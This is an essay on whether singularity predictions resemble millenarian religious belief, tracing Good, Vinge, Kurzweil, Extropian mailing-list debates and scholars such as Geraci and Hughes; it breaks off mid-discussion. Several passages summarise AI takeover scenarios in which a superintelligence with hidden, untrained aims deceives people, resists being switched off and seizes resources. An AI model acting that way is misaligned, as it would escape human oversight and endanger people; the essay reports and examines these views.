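# Singularity Predictions and Millenarian Belief: The Comparison and Whether It Holds

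## What millenarian belief is and what is predicted of machines

Some computer scientists, novelists and heads of technology companies expect machines to surpass human intelligence within decades and then transform or end human life. Many of them call this event the singularity. Since the 1990s, critics have argued that this expectation repeats a much older religious belief that the present order will soon give way to a perfected world. Scholars call that belief millenarianism but disagree about how to define it. The definition a critic adopts affects how similar the two beliefs appear.

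### Millenarian belief

Eschatology is teaching about the last events of history and the final fate of humanity. A religion can have an eschatology without expecting the end soon. Apocalypticism is the narrower belief that history is about to end in a revealed and decisive catastrophe, whether or not a better world follows. The word comes from the Greek for "unveiling". In *Avertive Apocalypticism* (2011), the folklorist Daniel Wojcik connects it with the sense that history has an underlying design which prophets or scriptures disclose. *Apocalypticism* (2021), a dictionary entry from the research centre CenSAMM, reports that people increasingly use the term in secular contexts as well.

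Millenarianism, which many scholars also call millennialism, includes the expectation of a better world. The name comes from the thousand-year reign of Christ in the Book of Revelation, but scholars apply it to Buddhist, Muslim, Maori and Native American movements too.

Some Protestants, many of them American evangelicals, believe in the Rapture. Paul's first letter to the Thessalonians describes living believers rising into the clouds to meet Christ. In the best-known reading, which the preacher John Nelson Darby popularised from about 1830, Christ removes believers from the earth before seven years of tribulation and comes back with them afterwards. The Catholic, Orthodox and Lutheran churches have no tradition of such a preliminary return. The Rapture is part of dispensationalism, a wider scheme of prophecy whose adherents believe that nobody can prevent the coming destruction. According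 to Wojcik, they often regard Middle East peace efforts as a denial of God's plan.

The classic definition of millenarian salvation is that of the historian Norman Cohn. His *The Pursuit of the Millennium* (1957) traced the apocalyptic beliefs of Nazis and Communists to medieval heresy, as the British Academy's memoir *Norman Rufus Colin Cohn* (2009) recounts, so the field took in professedly secular movements early on. Cohn gave the salvation that millenarians expect five marks:

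- It is collective: the faithful enjoy it as a group.
- It is earthly: it happens in this world and not in a heaven elsewhere.
- It is imminent, by which Cohn meant both soon and sudden.
- It is total: it brings perfection, not just an improvement on the present.
- Supernatural agencies bring it about, or help to.

Catherine Wessinger, a scholar of religion at Loyola University New Orleans, found this definition too narrow for the new religious movements she studied. Wessinger (2005) explains in *New Religious Movements* that members of Heaven's Gate, who killed themselves together in California in 1997, meant to leave their bodies and join a spacecraft, and never hoped for salvation on earth. Other groups expect extraterrestrials to change the world by natural laws, so "supernatural" does not describe what they believe in. Wessinger therefore defines millennialism as belief in an imminent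 transition to a collective salvation, earthly or heavenly, that frees the faithful from the unpleasant limitations of the human condition. A divine or superhuman agent brings about the transition, alone or with human help. CenSAMM's *Millenarianism, Millennialism, Chiliasm, and Millenarism* (2021) describes her definition as influential.

The two definitions differ most on the last of Cohn's marks. Wessinger (2024), in *Why Study Millennialism Today?*, quotes a stricter wording of that mark, which requires believers to consciously regard the agencies as supernatural. A group that expects flying saucers to obey physics would not meet this requirement, though it would still fit Wessinger's own definition.

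Wessinger also distinguishes two kinds of expectation. In catastrophic millennialism, believers think humanity is so corrupt that the old order must be destroyed violently before the new one can begin. In progressive millennialism, they think the world is improving and that people can create the collective salvation themselves by following a divine or superhuman plan. She arrived at the progressive type by studying Annie Besant (1847–1933), a British socialist who became a Theosophist. Besant believed that hidden Masters were guiding human evolution, and she announced the coming of a World-Teacher who would help found a new civilisation.

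Movements that Wessinger calls "progressive" can be sudden and violent. She classes Mao's Great Leap Forward, in which some thirty million people starved, and the Khmer Rouge as revolutionary movements of the progressive type. Groups also change between progressive and catastrophic outlooks. The Holy Order of MANS, which began among Californian hippies in the 1960s, first hoped for a New Age, but its expectations grew more catastrophic when it met opposition.

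Wojcik writes that most apocalyptic belief is fatalistic because it treats the course of history as fixed. In what he calls avertive apocalypticism, however, believers predict the imminent destruction of the world but think they can prevent or postpone it through particular spiritual or ritual acts. He uses the term avertive millennialism when they also expect those acts to bring about collective salvation.

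His cases include the followers of Veronica Lueken, a visionary in Queens, New York, who relayed messages from the Virgin Mary for more than twenty years. They expected a comet, a third world war and other disasters to kill three-quarters of mankind unless people repented and prayed. The Aetherius Society, a UFO religion, stores its members' prayers in "Spiritual Energy Batteries" and releases them to prevent wars and hurricanes. Both groups believe that human effort works only because it follows instructions from a higher power. Wessinger also applies the avertive category to the Nazis, who believed that Jews would destroy the Germans unless Germans killed them first.

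Wojcik extends the idea to secular warnings that invoke no divine plan, such as Jonathan Schell's *The Fate of the Earth* (1982), on nuclear war, and Al Gore's film *An Inconvenient Truth* (2006), on climate change. Schell and Gore described a possible catastrophe to persuade people to prevent it. The category is so wide that it includes both prayer against a comet and campaigns for disarmament, and Wojcik himself calls it exploratory.

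### The prediction about machines

The best-known early statement of the prediction is a paper by the British statistician I. J. Good, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, its successors could do better still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion".

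For the loop to run away, each improvement must also make at least one more improvement possible, on average. If the difficulty of the remaining problems grows faster than the machines' abilities, progress slows again.

Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. It would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He opened the paper by claiming that human survival depended on building such a machine early. He also guessed that man would construct this "deus ex machina", the god from the machine of ancient theatre, in his own image.

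Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, was largely responsible for popularizing the word "singularity". In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) argued that technology would soon create entities with greater than human intelligence, and that the change would be comparable to the rise of human life on earth. He thought this could happen in several ways. Computers might "wake up", as might large networks together with their users. Interfaces might join people so closely to machines that the pair counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain. He expected the event within thirty years, based on the steady growth of hardware. He wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030, and in 2003 he still considered that range reasonable.

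John von Neumann had already spoken of a "singularity" in human history, but Vinge took him to mean ordinary technical progress. Vinge considered superhuman intellect the essence of the singularity, because it would force people to discard their old models of the world.

Vinge was unsure that the singularity would happen, and he saw both danger and hope in it. He thought the strongest argument against his forecast was that programmers might never manage to organise powerful hardware into a superhuman mind. But he argued that if the singularity could happen, it would, because automation gives such an economic and military advantage that a government that banned it would only leave it to others. He listed the physical extinction of the human race among the possible results. He also wrote that people would start the process, much as a small disturbance triggers an avalanche, and could influence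 its initial conditions. In comments added in 2003, he wrote that it would be very hard to plan for a "hard takeoff", in which control passes to superhuman minds within a few hundred hours, while a "soft takeoff" over decades or more would leave time to experiment.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil wrote the most popular optimistic version of the prediction. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he extrapolated the exponential growth of computing to predict human-level machine intelligence by 2029 and the singularity by 2045. He kept both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). Kurzweil expects people to merge with their machines, escape ageing, and eventually free their minds from dependence on a biological body. These hopes belong to transhumanism, the view that people can and should use technology to go beyond human limits, including ageing and death.

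Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that works on the dangers of advanced AI, expect human extinction. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that a superintelligence, a mind that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task, would kill everyone on earth if it were built with anything like present methods. They reason that developers train AI systems rather than write their goals line by line, and that training can leave a system with aims that nobody chose and nobody can reliably detect. A superintelligence with such aims, they argue, would not need to hate people to destroy them, because almost any aim is easier to achieve with more energy and materials, and people depend on the same resources and might try to switch the machine off.

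*The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026), a critical essay on such warnings, describes the next step in the usual scenario, in which the machine overcomes people by deception, force or persuasion and gains enormous power. Yudkowsky and Soares add that people would get no second attempt. But their prediction applies only if someone builds the machine, and they call for an international halt to prevent that.

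These authors do not all make the same claim. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in a 1998 online discussion of Vinge's essay that "the singularity" could refer to at least three things. Verticality is the claim that technological development will at some point become extremely fast. Superintelligence is the claim that artificial minds will surpass human ones. Unpredictability is the claim that there is a point beyond which people today can foresee nothing, except perhaps what follows from the laws of physics.

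Bostrom argued that some of these claims could be true without the others. If engineers learned to assemble almost anything from individual molecules before anyone built a superintelligence, progress would be very fast by present standards. He would not expect a singularity, though, because human designers would still need years to work out complex products. He also doubted that the future would be unpredictable even if both other claims were true. Unless its makers blundered, a superintelligence would keep the values they had given it, so anyone who knew those values could foresee a good deal. And if nobody could know anything about the world after the singularity, there would be no reason to try to steer the event.

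Vinge answered that the great speed was just a plausible side effect of creating superintelligence. The economist Robin Hanson, who took part in the same discussion, thought the timing was the radical element. He observed that most people accept that enormous changes are possible over a billion years, whereas Vinge expected them within a few years of the first superhuman machines.

The forecasters differ over the three claims that Bostrom distinguishes. Good's argument links superintelligence to rapid change but does not require the result to be unknowable. Vinge, as Bostrom read him, seemed to accept all three. Kurzweil extends his curves past the arrival of superhuman machines, and Yudkowsky objected in 2007 that this conflicts with both Good's sudden upswing and Vinge's unpredictability. Yudkowsky and Soares say they cannot foresee the path but are confident of where it ends.

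More recent usage is looser still. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said "we are now in the singularity", and in the same remarks described a continuous exponential without any single tipping point. A continuous process is harder to compare with Judgement Day than a break in history that nobody can see past.

### The arguments within the comparison

Critics who call the prediction millenarian usually make several objections. In one essay, Thelot compares the AI scenario stage by stage with Jewish and Christian accounts of the last days, and mentions a list of more than 200 dates on which someone expected the apocalypse. Thelot treats the warnings as an expression of "repressed ancient anxieties" that should concern policymakers less, and objects that the promise of a digital heaven obscures the harm existing systems do, such as when facial recognition misidentifies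 Black people.

That passage of criticism draws on four arguments. The argument from resemblance is that the prediction has the structure of a millenarian belief and therefore deserves the same scepticism. The argument from origin is that people hold it because they inherited it from religion, or because it answers the same wishes and fears, and not because the evidence supports it. The argument from failed prophecies is that people have announced the end or transformation of the world many times and have always been wrong, so those who announce it now are probably wrong too. The argument from the effect on conduct is that the expectation, true or false, draws attention and effort away from choices people have to make now.

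## The first warnings, from people who expected the singularity

Some of the first people to compare the singularity with religious salvation were looking forward to the singularity themselves. In the 1990s they complained that other enthusiasts had begun to wait for superhuman machines much as some evangelicals wait for the Rapture. Most still thought machines could well transform human life, but worried that people who treated this as certain would neglect their present work and stop thinking about what kind of future they wanted.

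### The Extropians

Much of this criticism appeared on the email list of the Extropians, a transhumanist circle that formed in California in the late 1980s around the philosopher Max More. According to *The Extropian Creed*, an essay on the group, More and a friend published fifty copies of the first issue of their magazine, *Extropy*, in 1988, and the email list followed in 1991. The Extropians discussed life extension, space travel, machine intelligence and "uploading", which meant transferring a mind into a computer. Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Hanson all belonged to the circle.

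More's *The Extropian Principles* (1996) defined extropy as a measure of qualities such as intelligence, vitality and growth, and Extropianism as the philosophy that seeks to increase it. Outsiders had already noticed something religious about the Extropians. The London *Observer* introduced its cover story, McClellan's *The Tomorrow People* (1995), as a report on "a boundlessly optimistic Californian cult".

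### "Singularity-worship"

At the end of November 1996 the list was discussing cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope that future medicine can revive them. Yudkowsky wrote that revival would cost effectively nothing because it would happen after the singularity. Anders Sandberg (1996), a Swedish transhumanist, replied in the thread *Suspended Animation*. He complained of "singularity-worship" and said that many Extropians saw the event as "inevitable, easy and Destiny itself". He thought this belief had no more real support than belief in the inevitable dictatorship of the proletariat, and asked for a well-researched paper, if anyone had one.

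Sandberg's main point was that people could say roughly what repairing frozen cells would require, but not what the singularity would require. Repairing cells would be hard, and would take a good understanding of medicine and mature nanotechnology, meaning machinery that works at the scale of molecules. He argued that by putting revival after the singularity, Yudkowsky had replaced a difficult problem that engineers could study with a speculation in which every difficulty vanished. Sandberg did not say that the singularity was impossible, but he called it an interesting concept rather than a fact or a central tenet of Extropianism.

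Others joined in the same day. Forste (1996), in *Singularity-worship*, was distressed at how far talk of "the Rapture, er, I mean, Singularity" had taken over the list, even though no one agreed on what it was, when it would come or whether it would be good. Rogers (1996), who doubted the prediction, called it an excuse for doing nothing and thought people should act as though the singularity would never happen. E. Shaun Russell, whom Wakfer (1996) quoted a few days later, was reminded of the doomsayers' slogan "The end is near", in which "singularity" could just as well replace "end". Kurzweil titled his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*.

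The sharpest line in the thread was that the singularity had "all the earmarks of an idea that can lead to cultishness, and passivity". Yudkowsky later credited it to Sandberg, adding "I believe", but it is not in Sandberg's opening post. Max More probably wrote it. Yudkowsky quoted it that same evening in a reply addressed to "Lyle and More". The next day, Kittlitz (1996) quoted another subscriber who agreed with "Max's general point" and asked for more critical thinking. If More did write the line, the movement's founder was among the first to warn that one of its most exciting ideas could lead to cultishness.

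In that reply, Yudkowsky (1996) denied that he was idle. He divided problems into those people had to solve before the singularity, such as artificial intelligence and nanotechnology, and those they could leave until afterwards. He put whether superhuman minds would be ethical in the second group, and answered "of course". Nearly thirty years later he co-wrote a book arguing that such minds would kill everyone, so by his own later view he had postponed a question that people needed to settle in advance.

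Yudkowsky also denied taking his ideas from "the tradition of the Apocalypse", though he could see why they looked like religious ecstasy to others. He said that reading Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach* had taught him how hard it is to follow a greater mind, and that his own programming had taught him how much faster work goes when one is better at it. Others could dispute these reasons. But he also dismissed every argument against the singularity as the product of a "merely human mind", which left critics no way to argue against it, even though he allowed that he might be wrong.

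Peter McCluskey, another subscriber, found the singularity one of the strongest motives he knew. He reasoned that the more sudden the change, the easier it was to imagine one person making the difference between a future dominated by friendly beings and one dominated by hostile ones. Sandberg (1996) replied that McCluskey was unusual. He guessed that the idea would make 95 per cent of people passive, because the thought that individuals can change the entire future frightens them, and that most would ask their politicians to make sure it never happened. He cited no survey for the figure, and asking politicians to prevent the singularity is not passive.

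McCluskey admitted that the idea made him more complacent about a few things, such as cryonics research, which he ranked low anyway. Leitl (1996) replied, "The harm's done, already." He argued that the singularity was not certain and could be delayed indefinitely if growth levelled off. He also argued that so few scientists worked on freezing bodies that even one more competent researcher would make a large difference, and that people who expected superhuman minds to solve the problem might die before anyone solved it. In a postscript, he added that he was not doing cryonics research either.

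### The professor and the chickens

Yudkowsky conceded the point in August 1997, in *Sandberg 1, Yudkowsky 0* (Yudkowsky, 1997). He recounted that a professor he knew, who was working on more efficient chickens, had read and liked his essay on the singularity, then said he might as well retire because everything he did would soon be obsolete. Yudkowsky asked whether this work was not useful now, and whether feeding more people would not help bring the singularity about. The professor agreed and decided not to retire.

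This is slight evidence, since the professor had said only "perhaps" and a couple of questions changed his mind. But Yudkowsky claimed only that the idea *can* lead to passivity. The episode astonished him because he had drawn the opposite lesson from the singularity, that people could stop worrying about the far future and concentrate on near-term work. He asked the list how to present the idea without making people passive.

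Russell (1997) proposed telling people how a singularity comes about. He wrote that it takes technical people in many trades to make one, and that it would not happen if everyone sat back to worship it. In his view, anyone who forgot this might as well be waiting for a deity to bring salvation on a given date. His advice suits programmers better than the professor, who could reply that other people would build the machines whatever he did.

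Sandberg (1997) gave an answer that works even for someone who thinks the singularity is certain. He contrasted passive optimism, the belief that things will get better, with dynamic optimism, the belief that people can make them better. He suggested telling people that their individual choices could make different kinds of singularity more or less likely. A small elite might leave everyone else behind, all minds might merge into one, or many new kinds of being might appear.

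This answer assumes that people can say something useful about life after the singularity, but some Extropians thought they could not. In a thread called *Singularity Passivity*, also from August 1997, Rick Knight described "a well of apathy" building inside him. The singularity interested him, but he felt he was not allowed to imagine it, because other subscribers dismissed anyone's picture of it as too small. Clemmensen (1997) defended the restriction. He argued that a superintelligence could do anything the laws of physics permit, so discussing the world afterwards meant guessing at its motives, which he considered "equivalent to theology, not science". He wanted to discuss the period before the singularity, and how to limit social upheaval while speeding up technology.

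The professor had become discouraged because he thought his work would soon be worthless. Knight, however, had been told that the future held nothing he could picture and look forward to, so reassuring him that his work still mattered would not have helped.

### The 1998 symposium

Discussions like these tended to lose focus because each writer had a different singularity in mind. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson tried to keep the discussion to Vinge's version. He invited 34 people to comment on it in 1998, and 13 did. Vinge replied, and a two-week debate on the Extropian list followed in September. Much of the symposium concerned economics and the speed of change, but several contributors also discussed religion.

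The science-fiction writer David Brin placed Vinge's idea in a long tradition of hopes for human transcendence. Most of these hopes had been spiritual, but "techno-transcendentalism," the hope of reaching a higher state through knowledge and skill, had emerged in the last century. Brin's examples included Marxism, Freudianism, eugenics, the promise of nuclear power too cheap to meter, and the enthusiasm for space colonies. He wrote that such hopes often come with contempt for contemporary society and a belief in some kind of salvation outside it.

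Brin then said that he too thought a singularity highly likely, because the alternative was "simply too awful to accept". He argued that weapons of mass destruction were spreading so fast that humanity had to become saner and wiser quickly to survive them. That is a reason to hope for a singularity, but it isn't evidence that one will come. Brin's own account of bright people putting their faith in transcendental dreams shows how easily they mistake such hope for evidence.

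Damien Broderick, an Australian writer whose book *The Spike* (1997) was about the singularity, granted that people had heard such prophecies before, in religious revelations of the End Time and the Rapture. He thought it a pity that the forecasters' dates fell so close to those of the superstitious. He then quoted Sandberg, who had distinguished three versions of the singularity: the point at which progress starts to slow down, the date after which events become unpredictable, and the "Transcension", in which people change into something unknowable. Sandberg considered the Transcension the most dangerous version because it is the most overwhelming. He said its believers end discussions by claiming that nobody can predict anything about the world afterwards, much as religious believers invoke the will of God. In his view, they easily give it "eschatological overtones", see it as destiny,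 and feel helpless before it.

Broderick remained hopeful, writing that science promises to deliver what religions had placed in another world. But he wanted "hard thinking and public dialogue" instead of reverence, and warned that people who put off the analysis because the subject seemed too frightening or too silly would lose their chance to influence the outcome.

Hanson objected to the word "unknowable". Vinge had compared people trying to understand superhuman minds to goldfish trying to understand people. Hanson replied that goldfish fail because they seem incapable of abstract thought, whereas people can reason abstractly and have sciences of the mind. He expected the future to become gradually harder to foresee, as it always does, rather than impossible to foresee past some point. He complained that the word had become "a mental block" for many clever people. Vinge's fans regularly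 rebuked anyone who tried to analyse what came next, he said, and he asked Vinge to rebuke those fans.

The physicist Michael Nielsen also answered the view Clemmensen had taken the year before. He used the name "Defeatist Hypothesis" for the idea that prediction is pointless because technology will eventually do whatever physics allows. He pointed out that nobody yet knows everything physics rules out, and that researchers can find out more. They already have good reason to think that even a dominant machine could not signal faster than light, and they have proved that some computational problems have no efficient solution.

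Of the symposium's contributors, More made the religious comparison most directly. The singularity, he wrote, combines technological excitement with "the essence of Christian apocalyptic and millenarian hopes". He thought the idea's appeal was a reason to examine it with particular care, not a refutation of it, and he argued on economic grounds that change would come as a "Surge", rapid but continuous. Another contributor blamed the mathematical term "singularity" for encouraging people with "apocalyptic tendencies" to imagine an instantaneous jump, and suggested calling the event "the transcendence", which also has strong religious connotations.

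Vinge readily softened his claim that the post-human world was unknowable. In the list debate (selected posts in Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998), he wrote that he liked speculating about that world, usually after admitting that he had no business doing so. Hanson concluded with some exasperation that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that superhuman minds would bring big changes. But Vinge's essay had supplied the image of an opaque wall across the future, and his admirers had taken it more seriously than he did.

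### Jokes about the Rapture

Popular accounts usually trace "the rapture for nerds", now a standard jibe at the singularity, to Ken MacLeod's novel *The Cassini Division* (1998). Forste had made much the same joke about fellow believers on the Extropian list two years earlier. The Extropians also had a satirical dictionary, *Godling's Glossary*. Krüger (2021), in *"The Singularity is near!" Visions of Artificial Intelligence in Posthumanism and Transhumanism*, quotes its entry for the singularity, which begins "The Techno-Rapture" and then describes a black hole in the Extropian worldview. Yudkowsky referred to the glossary in December 1996, so the glossary is at least that old, though the entry may be later.

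By April 2001 the list had a thread called *Singurapture*. A subscriber using the name Zero Powers wrote that most people there summed up their hopes in the word "singularity", and that a friendly superintelligence offered the best chance of ending religious hatred, hunger, poverty and incurable disease. Sandberg (2001) answered that most of these problems were already tractable, since people could change policies, abolish customs duties, or found an aid organisation to spread education over the internet.

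Sandberg also doubted that adding a superintelligence to the world would do much for such problems. If it declared the war on drugs a mistake, he asked, would politicians change their minds or say the machine was wrong? This objection depends on the machine being able only to give advice, and both Yudkowsky and Vinge expected it to do more. Sandberg's practical conclusion, that people should take radical possibilities into account but not *rely* on them, doesn't depend on the objection. He imagined "business as usual" on a steadily grander scale, not an end of history.

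### Passive Singularitarians

Yudkowsky had meanwhile tried to define Singularitarians by their activity. According to Krüger, his 1999 *Singularitarian Principles* describes them as "partisans" who consider the singularity highly desirable and work towards it, and sharply separates the singularity from religious ideas. Krüger still finds "messianic optimism" in the young Yudkowsky, who wrote that he was working to save everyone and solve all the world's problems. Working for the singularity may cure passivity, but it does not make the hope any less like a hope for salvation, since Annie Besant and the other progressive millennialists Wessinger describes also worked hard for the salvation they hoped for.

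More gave the idle believers a name in an interview with Kurzweil, *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (2002). He still expected a singularity, as a surge, not before 2020, probably not after 2100, and most likely around the middle of the century. But he did not think it inevitable. He thought it would take hard work, determination, some wisdom and some luck, and that a biological war or a cultural revolt against change might prevent it.

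Max More said that people everywhere attach themselves, without rational thought, to beliefs that promise salvation, such as the Rapture, which attracts millions. He feared that this habit would "hijack" the singularity. He thought the danger was greater if people expected the event at a particular moment, and greater still if they saw it as the inevitable result of other people's work. He called those who gave up responsibility for the future in this way "Passive Singularitarians". In his view, Vinge's talk of throwing away all the old rules, perhaps in the blink of an eye, came dangerously close to encouraging belief in a "Future Rapture".

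More had seen a version of this among people who hoped to live for centuries. A distressing number of them apparently neither exercised nor ate well, because they trusted medicine to cure ageing before they died. This is a better example than the professor's chickens because the neglect harms the believers themselves, and even if they are right about the cure, it makes them less likely to live to receive it. More offered no figures, though, and people who expect no such cure also neglect their health. He insisted that the fault was not inherent in the concept of the singularity, which he thought might also replace much more unreasonable beliefs.

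Kurzweil reversed the charge of hijacking. He replied that the longing for salvation was not necessarily irrational, and that perhaps people have it in order to anticipate the singularity. In that case, irrational religions had hijacked the singularity. He offered this only as a possibility and did not explain how an event that had not yet happened could have given people a longing for it.

He shared More's dislike of passivity because technology could do harm as well as good, and could go badly wrong on the way to the singularity. But he rejected More's suggestion that a cultural revolt might stop the process. He argued that two world wars and the Great Depression had barely disturbed the underlying trends, and that halting technological progress was "essentially impossible". Three years later he also published a date for the singularity. He had accepted More's warning against passivity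 but still believed in a fixed date and an inevitable outcome, the two beliefs More thought most likely to cause it.

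## Do the predictions resemble millenarian belief?

More and Sandberg noticed a religious tone in the way their friends talked about the singularity. From 2008 onwards, scholars compared the two sets of beliefs in detail. When critics use such comparisons as a reason for scepticism, their argument from resemblance has five steps:

1. Millenarian beliefs share certain marks.
2. The prediction about machines has those marks.
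3. The prediction is therefore a millenarian belief.
4. Millenarian beliefs deserve strong doubt.
5. The prediction therefore deserves the same doubt.

Most of the published work supports the second step. Critics say less about the last two, although the argument depends on them. Outsiders doubted Veronica Lueken's prediction of a comet because her visions were the only evidence for it, not because she expected it soon. If people doubt millenarian beliefs because the evidence is poor, a belief with the same features and better evidence need not deserve the same doubt.

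Some marks of millenarian belief make a claim less likely to be true. Perfection is harder to achieve than improvement, and a great change within twenty years is less likely than the same change at some point in the next thousand. Anyone who predicts perfection or imminent change needs more evidence, but the marks alone cannot show whether they have it.

### Geraci's "Apocalyptic AI"

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion at Manhattan College, made the best-known case for the resemblance. *Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2008) identified three major elements of early Jewish and Christian apocalypticism: alienation within the world, desire for a heavenly new world, and the transformation of human beings so they can live there in purified bodies. Geraci found all three in popular books on robotics and AI, whose writers presented them with the authority of science. He drew mainly on Kurzweil and Hans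 Moravec, a pioneer of mobile robots who wrote *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot* (1999).

*The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2010) sets out the parallels with references to books from both sides. The ancient ones include works such as 4 Ezra, 2 Baruch and the Book of Revelation. The ancient writers believed that forces of evil made good people suffer, and that God would soon defeat them and establish a kingdom free of evil. Because sin had tainted human beings, they would need glorified, angelic bodies to live there.

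For Moravec and Kurzweil, the source of alienation is the body. People learn slowly, forget quickly and die after a few decades. Moravec called the "wanton loss of knowledge and function" the worst aspect of personal death. Their new world is virtual, and intelligent machines live there alongside people who have copied their minds into computers. Moravec expected robots to spread across space and leave behind "a subtler world, with less action and even more thought". Kurzweil expected the "dumb" matter of the universe to become intelligent.

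In these predictions, uploading is the counterpart to the purified bodies of millenarian belief. Uploaded minds would live in robots at first and later do without physical bodies. They could learn whatever they wanted and would never have to die, because they could make copies of themselves. With enough computing power, they could resurrect the dead by simulating them almost perfectly. This depends on Moravec and Kurzweil's shared theory that a person is a pattern and not a particular body. If that theory is wrong, the simulations would be new people who resembled the dead.

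Geraci adds that these authors think the outcome is inevitable, just as the ancient writers thought God's plan was. Kurzweil relies on a "law of accelerating returns", by which orderly systems such as human culture develop exponentially. Hugo de Garis, whom Geraci also discusses, suggested that the rise of supremely intelligent machines might be inherent in the laws of physics.

The comparison suits Moravec well because the three elements depend on one another in the same way. The body's limits make people long for a new world without them, and people need new bodies to enter it. But "alienation" covers two different complaints. An excerpt in ThePrint from a later book by Geraci describes the ancient faithful as suffering because evil reigned. Moravec complained of forgetting and death, which affect good and bad people alike. Many people resent forgetting and death without expecting a new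 world.

Geraci also found exceptions among the writers he studied. Kevin Warwick, a British roboticist, expected people to add computers to their brains but keep their bodies. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion has none of the three elements, since it requires neither a hatred of the body nor a virtual world. A reader could therefore accept everything Geraci says about Moravec and still expect machines to surpass human intelligence.

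At first Geraci did not argue against that expectation. In 2010 he wrote that the promises were important to public debate "whether or not they are plausible". An unnamed contributor to CenSAMM's *Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypse* similarly calls it "beside the point" whether Moravec, Kurzweil and the others succeed. But in *Engineering Prophecies*, an essay from about 2018, Geraci wrote that the religious parallels "call into question the likelihood of transcendent machines". He suggested that this was because no apocalyptic vision has yet come true. That is the argument from failed prophecies, so even here the resemblance by itself gives little reason to doubt the predictions.

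### Comparisons with evangelical books

On 20 May 2011, the day before the preacher Harold Camping expected Judgement Day, a post at First Things, a religious magazine, listed eight similarities between the Rapture and the singularity. Both are supposed to happen at a specific moment, defeat death, begin a new age and give people immortal bodies. The list also included the claim that belief in the singularity rests on faith, but the post did not establish this, and people who expect the singularity deny it. The post mentioned no differences, so readers could not judge from it how similar the two ideas are.

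The following year, the theologian Ronald Cole-Turner made a more careful comparison between Kurzweil and three bestselling evangelical authors: Hal Lindsey, Rick Warren and Rob Bell. Lindsey's *The Late Great Planet Earth* (1970), written with Carole Carlson, gives a full timetable that runs through the Rapture, the tribulation and the return of Christ to a thousand years of peace, a last rebellion, and a new heaven and earth. Cole-Turner found that Lindsey and Kurzweil agree that radical changes will come within a generation, that they will come in distinct stages, and that people can know the stages in advance.

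Lindsey thought technology only magnified the effects of human sin and that God alone could rescue the world, whereas Kurzweil expects technology to bring about the transformation. Cole-Turner warned against overstating this difference, because in Kurzweil's account people also lose their leading role once superhuman minds take over. He also contrasted Lindsey's God, who exists from the beginning, with Kurzweil's godlike intelligence, which appears only at the end as a product of the process.

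Warren's and Bell's beliefs resemble Kurzweil's timetable less closely. Warren thinks it is futile to speculate about when Christ will return. Bell thinks heaven is already coming about in this world and that people help God make it. How closely the prediction resembles Christian belief therefore depends partly on which Christians the critic compares it with.

Religious and transhumanist writers can also use similar language to mean different things. Warren tells each reader "You are a work in progress", and Bostrom has written that transhumanists see human nature as a work in progress. Warren means that God gradually improves a believer's character, while Bostrom means that people can learn to redesign human nature themselves. Warren also warns that the wish to become a god is Satan's oldest temptation.

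### Hughes's types and their biases

James Hughes, a sociologist and himself a transhumanist, wanted to use the comparison to improve forecasts. His chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008) begins with three Christian positions on what people can do to bring about the millennium:

- Premillennialists expect things to get much worse before Christ returns, and most think people cannot affect the timing or the outcome.
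- Amillennialists believe the millennium has already begun, through an institution such as the Church.
- Post-millennialists believe people must accomplish certain things first, such as establishing Christian rule.

Hughes finds a Marxist version of each. Some Marxists waited for capitalism to destroy itself by its own laws. Some foreign admirers of Stalin or Mao believed he had already created a paradise. Leninists thought the workers needed a revolutionary party to lead them.

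Hughes derives four biases in judging risk from these types and from utopian, apocalyptic and messianic movements. Utopians are too optimistic and apocalyptic believers too pessimistic. Fatalists think human action can make no difference. Messianic believers think one person, group or project has a unique role in bringing about the millennium. A forecaster can have more than one of these biases. Kurzweil, whom Hughes calls "uniformly utopian", also thinks nobody can stop technological progress.

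Hughes admits that any of these attitudes can be correct. He considers the fear people felt during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 "entirely warranted". Individuals such as Gandhi sometimes have a unique role in history, and humanity could do nothing about a burst of gamma rays from colliding neutron stars. Fitting one of his types therefore does not make a forecast wrong. He recommends that forecasters use the types to check whether they are ignoring evidence that would weaken their hopes or fears.

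According to Hughes, all four biases lead people to underestimate politics and collective action. By that standard, Yudkowsky has become less millenarian since 1996, because he now asks governments to agree on a halt. Kurzweil's fatalism about technology fits Hughes's description much better.

Hughes also thinks apocalyptic anxiety can be useful. Before 2000, many people feared that computers storing years as two digits would fail at the turn of the century. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs and replacements. Many analysts believe this prevented serious failures, though Hughes notes that others still dispute whether all of it was necessary. He argues that fear of bioterrorism had a worse effect in the United States because it drew attention away from natural pandemics, which were more likely and more deadly.

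### The warnings of doom

Geraci and Cole-Turner wrote mostly about people who hoped for the singularity. In February 2026, two essayists applied the comparison to people who fear it.

Thelot describes a millenarian story in six stages. People live in a spoiled world, hear a prophecy, go through a time of trials, and reach a crisis that threatens humanity's survival. A divine or other extraordinary intervention then saves them, and utopia follows. In the AI version, the prophecy is that technology will free people from their flawed minds and bodies. The trials are job losses and social upheaval, and the crisis is the danger that a superintelligence will not share human values. The researcher who solves this "alignment problem" takes the place of the divine rescuer and makes an age of abundance possible. Thelot also compares the superintelligence with the Antichrist, because it might deceive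 people by pretending to be good.

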